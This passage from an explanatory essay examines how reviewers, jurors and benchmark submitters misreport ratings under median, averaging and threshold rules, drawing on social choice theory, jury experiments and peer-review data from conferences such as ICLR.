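Larger improvements are possible when beliefs are lopsided or polarised. Suppose half of a large panel believes 0 and the other half believes 10. The average belief is 5, while the median is 0 or 10, an error of five points. Adding evenly spaced phantoms brings the result to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error on very large panels is 1/4 for the median and 1/16 for evenly spaced phantoms, and that no strategy-proof rule of Moulin's kind can do better than 1/16. The square root of 1/16 is 0.25, which is also the largest gap between strategic and honest averaging, because both figures describe the same rule.

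Jennings and colleagues give two more reasons to choose evenly spaced phantoms. They produce the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that if 30% of reviewers report 10 and the rest report 0, the result is 3. The rule also minimises the expected squared distance to the reviewers' beliefs when every belief on the scale is equally likely. The plain median can be more accurate when beliefs cluster closely. Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two for bell-shaped distributions and found that evenly spaced phantoms did better in most cases, with an advantage that depended mainly on how widely beliefs were spread.

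On a scale of low, medium, high and critical, neither "evenly spaced" nor an average has a clear meaning until someone assigns numbers to the levels. Dietrich and List point out that the median requires only that the levels be ranked, so it gives the same level whether a critical finding counts four or ten times as much as a medium one.

The median's resistance to manipulation also makes it insensitive to some differences in scores. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, compare a paper scored 1, 3 and 4 with one scored 2, 3 and 9. Both have a median of 3, even though the second paper's lowest and highest scores are higher. They propose that a rule should always rank the second paper higher in such cases, but they prove that no continuous, strategy-proof rule can do this if it also respects unanimous scores.

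If a rule scores each paper separately and every drop in a report lowers the result, a reviewer who thinks the result is too high can always gain by reporting a slightly lower score. An organiser who wants every report to count must therefore accept some incentive to exaggerate.

### Several items and several criteria

Most review panels rate more than one problem. Jennings and colleagues extend the theory to several items by assuming that a reviewer's preferences about one item don't depend on the results for the others. Under that assumption, an organiser can use a median for each item separately.

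The median is strategy-proof for a reviewer who wants each bug's score to be accurate. That assumption fails if a team fixes only the bug with the highest score. Suppose a reviewer wants the team to fix bug A and believes it rates 6, the other four reviewers rate it 4, 5, 7 and 8, and bug B has a median of 6.5. If the reviewer reports 6, bug A's median is 6 and the team fixes bug B. If the reviewer reports 10, bug A's median rises to 7 and the team fixes bug A.

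Building one rating from several criteria creates another difficulty. Conferences often ask reviewers to score a paper on criteria such as originality and technical quality, and then to give an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so a paper's fate can depend on who happens to read it. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning one function from all the reviews to convert criteria scores into recommendations. The function must never give a lower recommendation for higher criteria scores. Within that limit, it should minimise

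[ Σ over reviewers ( Σ over papers |y − f(x)|^p )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

Here x stands for the criteria scores a reviewer gave a paper, y for the reviewer's recommendation, and f(x) for the recommendation the learned function gives. A larger p gives more weight to a reviewer's biggest disagreements with the function, and a larger q gives more weight to the reviewers who disagree with it most.

Noothigattu and colleagues set three requirements. If all reviewers make the same recommendation for a paper, the paper should receive it. A paper whose sorted recommendations are at least as high as another's should not receive a lower score. Reviewers should not be able to bring the scores closer to their own recommendations by misreporting them. Only p = q = 1 meets all three requirements. With these values, each paper receives the median of its recommendations, or the lower of the middle two if there is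 an even number.

A small example shows why a larger q doesn't remove the incentive. If two reviewers recommend 0 and 1 for the only paper, the learned function gives it 0.5. As under averaging, the second reviewer can report 2 to raise the score to 1, which is the score they wanted.

They also applied the method to 9,197 reviews from a 2017 artificial intelligence conference. It selected 79.2% of the papers that the conference had accepted, so it would have changed a substantial minority of decisions. The reviewers wrote under the conference's usual procedure, so the data can't show whether the method would have made them more honest.

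The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores, so that they disagree only about the recommendation. Barceló and colleagues show that strategy-proofness fails when criteria scores differ, and that a tiny misreport can bring a large gain. In a version of their example with three reviewers, two papers and a single criterion, the reports are:

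| Reviewer | Paper A: criterion score, recommendation | Paper B: criterion score, recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 5.9, 8 |
| 2 | 6, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 6, 4 | 7, 8 |

Reviewer 1 recommends 8 for a criterion score of 5.9, while the other two recommend 4 for a score of 6. The learned function can't give a higher recommendation to a lower criterion score, so it follows the majority and cuts reviewer 1's recommendation for paper B to 4. Paper B's three recommendations become 4, 4 and 8, with a median of 4. If reviewer 1 changes 5.9 to 6.1, the conflict disappears and the recommendation stays at 8. Paper B's median is then 8, as reviewer 1 wanted.

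The objection matters in practice because the organisers of AAAI 2022, a large artificial intelligence conference, used the method to find reviews with unusual weightings of the criteria. Restricting the learned function to a weighted sum of the criteria removes the sudden jumps, but Barceló and colleagues don't expect the restriction to restore strategy-proofness.

### Linked judgements

A fixed formula, like the one that produces CVSS scores, doesn't have to be learned from the reviews. But it links the final score to the answers that go into it, and taking the median of each separately can break that link. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and total output, where output must equal productivity times workers.

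| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, because 106 times 26 gives an output of 2,756 billion. The panel of four AI judges described earlier had a similar problem when it took separate medians of its two figures.

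Dietrich and List prove that any combination rule meeting four conditions will sometimes let a reviewer move the result on at least one item closer to their own judgement by misreporting. The rule must accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always produce a consistent result and treat all reviewers alike. It must also be neutral when the panel splits between two views, so that if the two camps swap views, the outcome swaps too. The theorem covers any set of judgements in which three or more values can conflict even though any smaller selection of them would be consistent. Whether reviewers misreport depends on what they know about the others and how much they care about honesty.

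Taking the median rating for each item gives consistent results when reviewers differ only in overall strictness, meaning that for any two reviewers, one rates every item at least as high as the other does. A single reviewer then supplies the median for all the items. A panel of strict and lenient reviewers might come close to this. The experts in the example don't, because expert 2 has the lowest estimate of productivity and the highest estimate of workers.

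The other alternative is to take medians only for the inputs and calculate output from them. In the example, the panel would adopt 106 thousand euros and 26 million workers and calculate output as 2,756 billion. This makes manipulation pointless for an expert who wants the inputs to be right, but not for one who cares only about output. Expert 1 believes output will be 2,900 billion. If this expert reports 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million, the median rises to 27.4 million and the calculated output to about 2,904 billion.

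A security panel that took the median answer to each CVSS question would face the same risk. A reviewer who cared only about the final score could misreport any answer that was close enough to the median to change it.

### When members hold different evidence

The proof that the median is strategy-proof assumes that reviewers know their ideal result without seeing anyone else's report. Members of the university committee in the previous section don't, because each sees only one aspect of the candidate. A member who scores the candidate 10 on one aspect and expects about 5 on the other four wants a result near 6, the average of all five. Under the median, this member does better to report 6 than 10, so the committee never learns about the 10.

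The median suits reviewers who all judge the same question from much the same evidence. If each reviewer judges a different aspect, the median can discard what only one of them knows, so it serves the committee badly even when every report is honest. If four aspects rate 2 and one rates 10, for example, the average is 3.6 but the median is 2, and the median would still be 2 if the fifth aspect rated 3.

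### Reviewers who want an extreme score

Some reviewers, such as those who compete with the people they review, want the highest or lowest possible score however severe they believe the problem is. The median is strategy-proof for them too, but only in the sense that they can't gain by misreporting the score they want. Reviewers who always want a 10 will report 10, so their report gives no information about the problem's severity.

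The median limits how much such reviewers can achieve. In the running example, if both reviewers who believe 6 wanted the highest possible score and reported 10, the mean would rise to 6.8 but the median would stay at 5. If a third reviewer did the same, the median would rise to 10. A majority can therefore set the median to any score on the scale, while a minority can move it only within the range of the other reviewers' reports.

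LIBOR is a realistic test because its traders had aims of this kind. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, used the banks' actual submissions to compare ways of calculating the benchmark. An earlier version of their study, *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, considers up to three banks manipulating together and finds that using the median, or enlarging the panel, substantially reduces their effect compared with a trimmed mean. The calculations measure how far banks could move the rate, so they are not evidence that traders would stop trying.

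The median can also reward misreporting when a reviewer's preferences have more than one peak. Suppose an engineer wants a bug either fixed at once or dropped, and dislikes a middling score that keeps it on the list for months. The engineer's favourite result is 10, and the other four reports are 1, 2, 5 and 5. Reporting 10 gives a median of 5, while reporting 0 gives 2, which the engineer may prefer.

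Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, compare rules by the range of preferences that could give a reviewer a reason to misreport. By this standard, the plain median on a panel of three or more is among the most manipulable of Moulin's rules, and rules with evenly spaced phantoms do better. Saporiti's (2007) result in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* favours the median. He studies reviewers whose preferences needn't be single-peaked, but who can be ordered from mild to strict so that if one prefers the higher of two results, everyone stricter does too. For such a panel, the only strategy-proof rules that treat reviewers alike and respect unanimity are those with every phantom at an end of the scale. An organiser who doubts that preferences are single-peaked therefore needs some idea of what they look like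 before choosing a rule.

### Groups acting together

Under the median, neither an individual nor a group can gain by misreporting if each reviewer wants the result to be close to their own belief. In a group that wants a higher result, every member believes the severity is above the median. Their honest reports are already above it, so raising them changes nothing. To move the median up, someone at or below it would have to report a severity above it, and that person would end up with a worse result.

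Payments and favours undo this protection, because they can compensate a reviewer for the worse result. In the running example, if the two reviewers who believe 6 persuade one of those who believe 5 to report 6, the median rises from 5 to 6, while the mean would rise by only 0.2. The protection also depends on a fixed panel, because anyone who can add a reviewer of their choice may be able to move the median without persuading anybody to lie.

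## What changes when flags trigger action at a threshold?

When flags trigger action at a threshold, a severity rating works as a vote on whether to act. Suppose a software team blocks a release whenever any reviewer rates a problem 8 or higher. One reviewer believes a problem rates 6, but thinks a 6 is bad enough to block. An honest rating wouldn't block the release, so the reviewer has a reason to report an 8. The median is strategy-proof for reviewers who want the score to be right, but this reviewer wants the release blocked, and any rating of 8 or higher will block it.

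### Ratings just above the cut-off

If a rating of 8 is enough to block a release, a 10 has no more effect. A reviewer who has any reason to stay near the truth, such as embarrassment if somebody checks the rating, will therefore choose the smallest exaggeration that works. If many reviewers reason this way, ratings bunch at 8, which covers problems they privately rate 6 or 7 as well as those they really rate 8. Reviewers who oppose a block report 7 for a problem they believe is an 8 or a 9. Under averaging, Rausser and colleagues instead predict bunching at the ends of the scale, where a report moves the average most.

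A reader can then learn little from the label except which action the reviewer wanted. A manager with ten problems rated 8 can't tell which to fix first. A fixed scoring formula only partly prevents exaggeration, because changing one answer can lift a CVSS score of 6 into the high band. The PACES rule on Clear Fails also created such a cut-off, so an examiner who thought a performance deserved a 2 but wanted the candidate to fail had a reason to give a 1.

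This bunching is a prediction from reviewers' incentives, but a cluster of 8s wouldn't show that incentives caused it, because many problems may really be 8s. A better test is to move the cut-off to 7 and see whether the cluster moves too. Even if it does, some reviewers may have come to read the cut-off score as "should block" and be honestly reporting that judgment instead of severity. Paying reviewers for accuracy does little to stop them from crossing a cut-off, because raising a score by the last small step barely reduces accuracy but changes the whole decision. AI agents under top-K selection face a similar cut-off, but its position depends on the other agents' reports.

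### Three thresholds for the same five reviewers

Suppose the five reviewers, who believe the severity is 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, each want action if they believe it is at least 6. Two want action and three don't.

| The team acts when | Honest reports | What one reviewer who believes 6 can do |
|---|---|---|
| The mean reaches 6 | Mean of 5.2, no action | Report 10, which raises the mean to 6.0 and triggers action |
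| Three of the five report 6 or more | Two such reports, no action | Nothing, because the honest 6 already counts in full |
| Anyone reports 8 or more | No such report, no action | Report 8, which triggers action |

When the team uses the mean, opponents can respond by lowering their own reports, and the reports escalate as before. Once both supporters report 10 and the reviewer who believes 4 reports 0, the mean is 6.0, and a reviewer who believes 5 can stop the action by reporting 4. The supporters can't respond because they already report the maximum. If everybody exaggerates fully, each reviewer who wants action adds 2 points to the mean and the others add nothing, so the mean reaches 6 only if at least three of the five want action, as in a majority vote. But if the opponents stay honest or don't notice the exaggeration, one exaggerator gets the action that a majority doesn't want.

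The three-of-five rule is the same as acting when the median reaches 6. It limits each reviewer to one vote, however high their report. A reviewer who believes the severity is 5 could still trigger action by reporting 6, but would want to only if they thought a 5 deserved action. Under any rule that counts the reports above a cut-off, reviewers of this kind gain by misreporting only if they disagree with the organiser about where the cut-off should be. When the team averages the reports, even a reviewer who accepts the cut-off can gain by misreporting.

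A reviewer who reports a severity of 8 for a problem they judge to be a 6 disagrees with the policy, and the severity scale is the only place to express the disagreement. A form could instead ask for the severity and a separate vote on the release, and only the vote would count toward the decision.

Under the single-flag rule, reviewers who oppose a block can't prevent it, because no low report can offset an 8. A block also becomes more likely as the panel grows. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wanting to block a given release, a panel of five blocks it 41% of the time and a panel of twenty 88% of the time.

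### When reviewers want the same thing

Thresholds can also distort reports when everyone agrees on the aim. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studied voters who all want the better of two options but hold different evidence about which is better. In their model, honest voting by everyone is not stable, because some voter can do better by voting against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict.

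A report matters only when it is pivotal, so a reviewer should consider what would be true if their report decided the outcome and choose the best report for that case. Their report would be decisive only if the other reviewers' flags formed a particular pattern, which is itself evidence.

A small example, with numbers from *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey by the same two economists, shows how this works. Three reviewers examine a possible flaw that is equally likely to be real or not. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. All three agree that the team should act only if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 70%. Each positive test multiplies the odds of a real flaw by four, and each negative test divides them by four:

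odds = 4^(positive tests − negative tests)

The chance that the flaw is real is therefore 98% after three positive tests, 80% after two, 20% after one and 2% after none.

Suppose action requires flags from all three reviewers, and one reviewer's test is negative. On that evidence alone, the chance of a real flaw is 20%. But this reviewer's report matters only if the other two have flagged the problem. If they are honest, both of their tests were positive, and with two positive tests and one negative, the chance is 80%. The reviewer should therefore flag the problem despite the negative test.

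If one flag is enough to trigger action, a reviewer with a positive test has the opposite problem. The flag matters only if neither colleague raises one. If the colleagues are honest, that means both had negative tests, so the positive test has a 20% chance of being right and the reviewer should stay silent.

When action needs flags from two of three reviewers, one reviewer's report changes the outcome only if the other two disagree. Those two reviewers' test results then cancel out, so each reviewer does best to follow their own test.

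When action requires one flag or three, reviewers have a reason to misreport, but not to ignore their evidence entirely. If reviewers with negative tests always flagged, a colleague's flag would carry no information and there would be no reason to defer to it. In the stable outcome, reviewers therefore misreport some of the time. The table shows the stable outcome in which reports still depend on the evidence, with the result if all reviewers were honest in brackets.

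| Flags needed | Stable behaviour | Acts on a false alarm | Misses a real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reviewers with a positive test flag only 36% of the time | 20% (49%) | 35% (1%) |
| Two | All reviewers are honest | 10% (10%) | 10% (10%) |
| Three | Reviewers with a negative test flag 8% of the time | 2% (1%) | 45% (49%) |

These reviewers misreport to correct a badly chosen threshold. Two positive tests are enough to justify action, so a threshold of three flags is too high and a threshold of one is too low. Given how they weigh the two kinds of error, the reviewers do better by misreporting than by reporting honestly under the same rule. McLennan (1998) proves a related result for any group with a common aim. If honest voting would let the group outperform each of its members, some stable pattern of voting does so too. Misreporting also makes individual reports less useful to anyone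 who reads them as evidence. A flag is weaker evidence of a problem when action requires unanimity, and the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that there is no problem when one flag is enough.

A majority rule doesn't guarantee honest flagging. Suppose three reviewers each use a test that detects 90% of real flaws but also gives a positive result for 40% of harmless ones, and they want to act whenever a flaw is more likely real than not. A positive test alone puts the chance that the flaw is real at 69%. But a reviewer's flag changes the outcome only when the other two split, and a split is much more common when the flaw is harmless, because a real flaw usually makes both tests positive. Taking the split into account lowers the chance to 46%, so a reviewer with a positive test should not flag. *Commitee decisions* explains that on a large panel, a tie among the others can outweigh a reviewer's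 own evidence.

Voters in these models can give only two reports, so they can lie but can't exaggerate, as Rausser and colleagues remark. On a severity scale with a cut-off, the equivalent lie is a rating on the opposite side of the cut-off from the reviewer's true assessment.

### Larger panels

Unanimity looks much worse on a jury of twelve. Suppose each juror's evidence is still right 80% of the time, but the jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure of guilt. If they all voted honestly, a unanimous jury would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion. In the stable outcome of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 58% of the time, and the jury convicts 0.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 65% of guilty ones. Both errors are rarer if seven votes are enough to convict. Honest voting is then stable, and the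 jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquits 1.9% of guilty ones.

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, the rate of false convictions rises slightly as the jury grows, to about 0.8%, because each juror relies more heavily on the others.

If one vote is enough to convict, the same jury never convicts anybody. A juror with evidence of guilt is only 80% sure, short of the required 90%, and the other jurors' silence can't make that juror more confident. According to the 1999 survey, innocent defendants face the greatest risk of conviction when three votes out of twelve are enough.

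A rule that lets any reviewer on a panel stop a release may therefore produce fewer flags than its designer expects. This prediction assumes that reviewers know the rule, have a good idea of their colleagues' accuracy, and think through a situation that may be very unlikely. Experiments can test whether people do this.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups vote on which of two states was true, much as a jury votes on guilt. Each participant first received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. They varied group size (three or six), the votes needed to "convict" (a majority or all), and whether a straw poll came before the vote.

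Participants generally followed their clues under majority rule, but many didn't under unanimity. Under unanimity, participants whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%, so the rate rose with group size as predicted, but by less.

The group verdicts fit the theory less well. The model predicts that false convictions under unanimity rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six. In the experiment they fell from 19% to 3%, and six-person groups convicted fewer innocents under unanimity than under majority rule.

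Part of the explanation is that a false conviction needs six votes at once, so false convictions become much rarer when each participant is somewhat less likely to vote to convict. If participants with innocent clues vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, the expected rate of false convictions drops from 19% to about 7%. Mistakes lower the rate further, because a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. A unanimity requirement may therefore protect the innocent better when voters make mistakes than when they are perfectly strategic.

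Later experiments also found strategic voting, but sometimes much less of it. Ali and colleagues (2008) observed it in groups of three and six, whether membership stayed fixed or changed after each decision. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) found it even when participants were given no probabilities.

*An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) tested juries of twelve. A die roll selected one of two cups, one with three red balls and one blue, the other with three blue and one red. Each juror privately drew a ball, then voted on which cup had been selected. A correct verdict paid each juror $4, a wrongful acquittal $2 and a wrongful conviction nothing, so to maximise expected earnings, a juror needed to be two-thirds sure before convicting.

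| Votes to convict by jurors with evidence of innocence | Predicted | Simultaneous voting | Voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve votes needed | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| Ten of twelve votes needed | 39% | 15% | 35% |

In 60 simultaneous votes under a unanimity rule, no jury convicted anybody, even though 21 of the defendants were guilty. A juror's vote mattered only if the other eleven all voted to convict. The chance of that was below 1%, since even jurors with evidence of guilt voted to convict only 78% of the time, so jurors had little reason to learn the strategy. Reviewers on a large panel that requires unanimity may also get almost no feedback showing that their reports matter.

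In theory, voting in turn can leave behaviour unchanged, because a strategic juror already assumes that the others' votes make their own pivotal. In practice, as the table shows, jurors voted to convict far more often when they could see earlier votes. In one of the unanimous juries that Anderson and colleagues describe, all twelve jurors voted to convict an innocent defendant, although eight of them, including the first four to vote, had evidence of innocence. The later jurors may have trusted the votes they saw, but the first juror went against the evidence with no earlier votes to follow. A review system that displays earlier flags can likewise lead every reviewer to flag an item when most of them have evidence against flagging it.

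### Do people really reason from being pivotal?

A juror who votes against their own evidence may not have reasoned as the theory describes. Under unanimity, they may vote to convict just to avoid being the only one who sets the defendant free. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, raise this objection to the earlier experiments and design one in which only the reasoning the theory describes could lead to the right vote.

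In each round, the experimenters drew a ball from a jar of red and blue balls. A participant who knew the mix but couldn't see the ball voted on its colour, along with two computers that could see it. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and red otherwise. The participant earned $2 if the majority named the right colour.

The best vote is always blue, even when nine of the ten balls are red. The participant's vote can count only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. Working this out takes no calculation, and the participant doesn't have to guess how anyone else will behave.

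Even so, 79% of participants failed to vote strategically when they received no feedback, and 50% still failed when they received detailed feedback after each round. When a new group saw the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22% failed to draw the right conclusion. But 79% of those who succeeded then failed the original version, so most could interpret a disagreement they saw but not one they had to imagine. Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics* reports a more favourable result. Many participants acted as if they understood being pivotal in several variations of the jury game, though they largely failed in another.

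Pivotal reasoning is a less reliable prediction for human reviewers than simple exaggeration by someone who wants a release blocked. A reviewer who reports 8 because 8 blocks the release only needs to know the threshold. A reviewer who reasons pivotally has to imagine a case that has not yet happened, in which their own flag decides the outcome, and flag the problem because their colleagues must have had good reasons to flag it. Many people fail to do this even when the experimenter has removed every other difficulty.

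### Sharing the evidence first

Reviewers with a common aim can easily avoid this problem by telling one another what they found before they vote. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which honest voting becomes stable once jurors can communicate. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' straw polls, about 90% of participants revealed their clue truthfully. When the poll wasn't tied, 83% then voted with its majority.

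Coughlan's other solution is to require unanimity for acquittal as well as conviction and to hold a new trial if the jury splits. A juror is then pivotal when the others all vote to convict or all vote to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer evidence of guilt. Honest voting can be stable, but reaching a verdict may take many trials. If each juror's evidence is right 80% of the time, twelve honest jurors agree in only about 7% of trials, so a verdict would take about fifteen juries on average. Feddersen and Pesendorfer object in their survey that one jury as large as all those juries combined would make fewer errors by majority vote.

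The objection doesn't apply to small panels. Three honest reviewers with the same quality of evidence all agree 52% of the time. Sending every split decision to a fresh panel would take fewer than six reviewers on average and give the wrong answer 1.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a majority vote of seven. This assumes that the new reviewers bring independent evidence, which several copies of the same AI model may not do.

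Discussion among reviewers works only when their aims are similar enough. If one reviewer wants the release blocked at a severity of 6 and the rest of the panel would wait for an 8, that reviewer has the same reason to overstate the evidence in the discussion as in the final rating.

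## Do human reviewers mark rivals down when it pays?

Reviewers who compete with the people they judge, such as students graded on a curve, can improve their standing by exaggerating the severity of a rival's faults. Experiments show that people do this when it benefits them, though much less than a purely selfish strategy would require. Establishing how often it happens at real conferences is harder.

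### Drawings and a shared prize

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, modeled scientific publishing in a small laboratory experiment. One of the experimenters describes the study in The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions, much as scientists choose a journal. In each round, every participant also scored three images by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for their artists.

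In one condition, every displayed image earned the same fixed sum, so one artist's success didn't reduce what the others earned. In the other, the successful artists divided the reward. If four artists share 12 dollars, for example, each gets 3, but if a reviewer keeps one of them out, the other three get 4 each. Reviewers therefore had a reason to mark down images submitted to the same exhibition as their own.

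Some reviewers marked rivals down when the artists shared the reward, and reviewers of the same image agreed less. The condition with fixed rewards is an important control because artists who choose the same exhibition might differ from other artists in taste or skill. They make the same choice under both payment schemes, but they are rivals only when they share the reward.

Competition also made reviewing less accurate. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from outsiders with no stake in the results. Reviewers rejected more images when artists shared the reward, but the displayed images were rated no better on average because the extra rejections included good work as well as bad.

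A drawing has no correct score, so a reviewer could give a low one without risking an obvious error. The reviews were also anonymous, and nobody's career depended on them. These conditions make it easier to mark a rival down than it would be for an engineer who must point to a fault in a program and defend the rating to colleagues.

### Envelopes and a 25-dollar bonus

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured the distortion directly with a more objective task. They had 160 students work in groups of eight. For 30 minutes, each student printed letters, addressed envelopes by hand and filled them. The students then counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. A supervisor did the same. A student's adjusted output was the count multiplied by the quality rating. The experimenters also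 hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the outcome, to count and rate everything again.

Under a piece rate, students earned one dollar per adjusted envelope. In the tournaments, the student with the highest adjusted output also received a 25-dollar bonus. In one version of the tournament, only the supervisor's assessment affected pay. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and seven from the student's rivals.

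| Average per student | Piece rate | Bonus, only the supervisor's assessment counts | Bonus, rivals' assessments count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted output according to the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted output according to the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Difference between students and letter carrier | +0.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

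When their assessments could win them the bonus, students credited their rivals with about two fewer adjusted envelopes (21%) than the letter carrier did. Under the piece rate, they credited each other with slightly more than the carrier did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In half of the piece-rate sessions, the students' assessments also affected each other's pay, and the results were much the same. So being able to lower someone's pay was not enough to produce low ratings unless the students were also competing.

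Students marked each other down by about one envelope even in the tournament where their assessments didn't affect pay. This difference was only marginally significant, but if it is real, it suggests that competition itself makes people judge rivals more harshly. Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the markdown in the other tournament to this emotional response and 53% to strategy, which assumes that the two effects add up.

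The most profitable strategy was to report zero envelopes for all seven rivals, but students rarely reported zero for anyone. When assessments counted, only nine of about 280 reports of one another's output were zero. Most of the distortion was less blatant. Students systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more than they had, and typically reported a lead of four envelopes as three.

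Students distorted quality ratings more readily than counts. When a rival had completed the same number of envelopes as the rater, the rater scored the rival's quality about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did on a 0-to-1 scale. Carpenter and colleagues had expected this, because handwriting quality is a matter of opinion and a reviewer can excuse an unfair opinion more easily than a false count. A severity rating is more like the handwriting score than the envelope count, so it may be just as easy to distort.

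The prospect of unfair ratings also discouraged work. Only 60% of students expected an accurate count when rivals' assessments affected the bonus, and students in this tournament completed fewer envelopes than those who had no bonus to win. Their expectations statistically account for the fall in adjusted output.

Each group worked for only one period, so the students could not learn from earlier rounds whether marking rivals down helped them. They might have done it more with practice, or been more honest if they had expected to work together again.

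Olckers and Walsh cite a 2019 study by Huang and colleagues in which employees lowered the grades they gave coworkers when competing for promotion. They also cite a study by Hussam and colleagues in which entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family in their reports. Favouring friends and family can help a competitor instead of hurting one, and a reviewer may do it without wanting the prize.

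### What conference ratings can and can't show

Conferences provide far more ratings than any laboratory, but their reviewers aren't assigned to compete or not. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias*, published in *Psychological Science*, covers 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters submitted to three annual conferences. Reviewers who had posters of their own gave lower average ratings than reviewers who had none. Rivalry would produce this pattern, but so would an honest belief that one's own work is better than average, which is the tendency the study was designed to examine. Reviewers who overrate their own posters may hold other posters to too high a standard without intending to harm their rivals.

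Reviewers may also mark rivals down honestly, because experts are better at finding faults. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports on a study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew a field best. These reviewers are also the most likely to have competing work, so a low score from a close competitor could reflect either expertise or self-interest.

Fields also use rating scales differently. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Papers in the twenty topics with the lowest acceptance rates scored an average of 4.49, compared with 5.11 in the twenty topics with the highest. Even among papers from 2026 that averaged about 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about six percentage points.

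A low score may therefore reflect a strict field, a weak group of papers or both, and the ICLR data can't separate these causes. Both make rivalry harder to detect, because reviewers usually judge papers from their own field. If authors who also review are more common in strict fields, they will give lower scores on average than other reviewers, even if none is trying to hurt a competitor. A fair test would have to compare scores within a topic, and ideally compare how the same reviewer rates work that does and doesn't compete with their own.

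Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, examined the ratings that ICLR reviewers gave before authors replied. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 11,423. The share of low ratings stayed near a third, and the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. If more and more reviewers had been marking rivals down, low ratings should have become more common, and reviewers of the same paper should have disagreed more, as they did in the art game.

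This is weak evidence that the problem isn't growing. It doesn't rule out a constant amount of sabotage, which would leave both figures unchanged. Competition also may not have increased much, since ICLR accepted about 32% of reviewed papers in both 2024 and 2025.

A single low rating may still greatly reduce a paper's chance of acceptance. Arbuzov and colleagues found that about three in ten of the papers that authors didn't withdraw had one rating at least two points below all the others. In half of these cases, the reviewer later raised the low rating, which someone trying to get a rival rejected would have little reason to do. The conference accepted 53% of the papers whose low rating rose and 19% of those whose low rating didn't. Part of this gap may exist because better papers were more likely to persuade the reviewer, and some reviewers may have changed their ratings to match a decision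 that was already clear.

A low rating can hurt its target, but the reviewer who gives it gains very little at a conference of this size. In a simulation of ICLR 2027 by Arbuzov and colleagues, 21% of the 40,458 papers, or about 8,500, tie at the average rating where the acceptance line falls, and chance decides which of them get in. If a low rating keeps out a paper that would otherwise have been accepted, it frees one place and raises each tied paper's chance by about one in 8,500. A student competing with seven others for a single bonus has much more to gain from an unfair rating.

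This calculation may understate the motive. If the people who make the final decision compare papers on the same topic, a reviewer's own paper competes with perhaps a dozen others, not thousands. A reviewer may also want to delay a competitor who is about to publish the same discovery, whatever happens to the reviewer's own submission.

Some researchers are convinced that sabotage occurs. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) quote a 2008 complaint by Langford that reviewers reject good papers because they are concerned "with rejecting a competitor". They also cite a model by Thurner and Hanel in which even a small number of selfish reviewers drastically lowers scientific standards. Langford's complaint is an opinion, and the model describes the effect of selfish reviewers without measuring how common they are.

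More reviewers may now be competing with the authors they review. ICLR 2027 limited each author to one submission without an eligible reviewer among its authors, which spreads the workload but also brings more competitors into the reviewing pool. The case for protecting conferences from rivalry is based more on laboratory results and the structure of the incentives than on measurements of sabotage at conferences.

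### Why the median doesn't stop a rival

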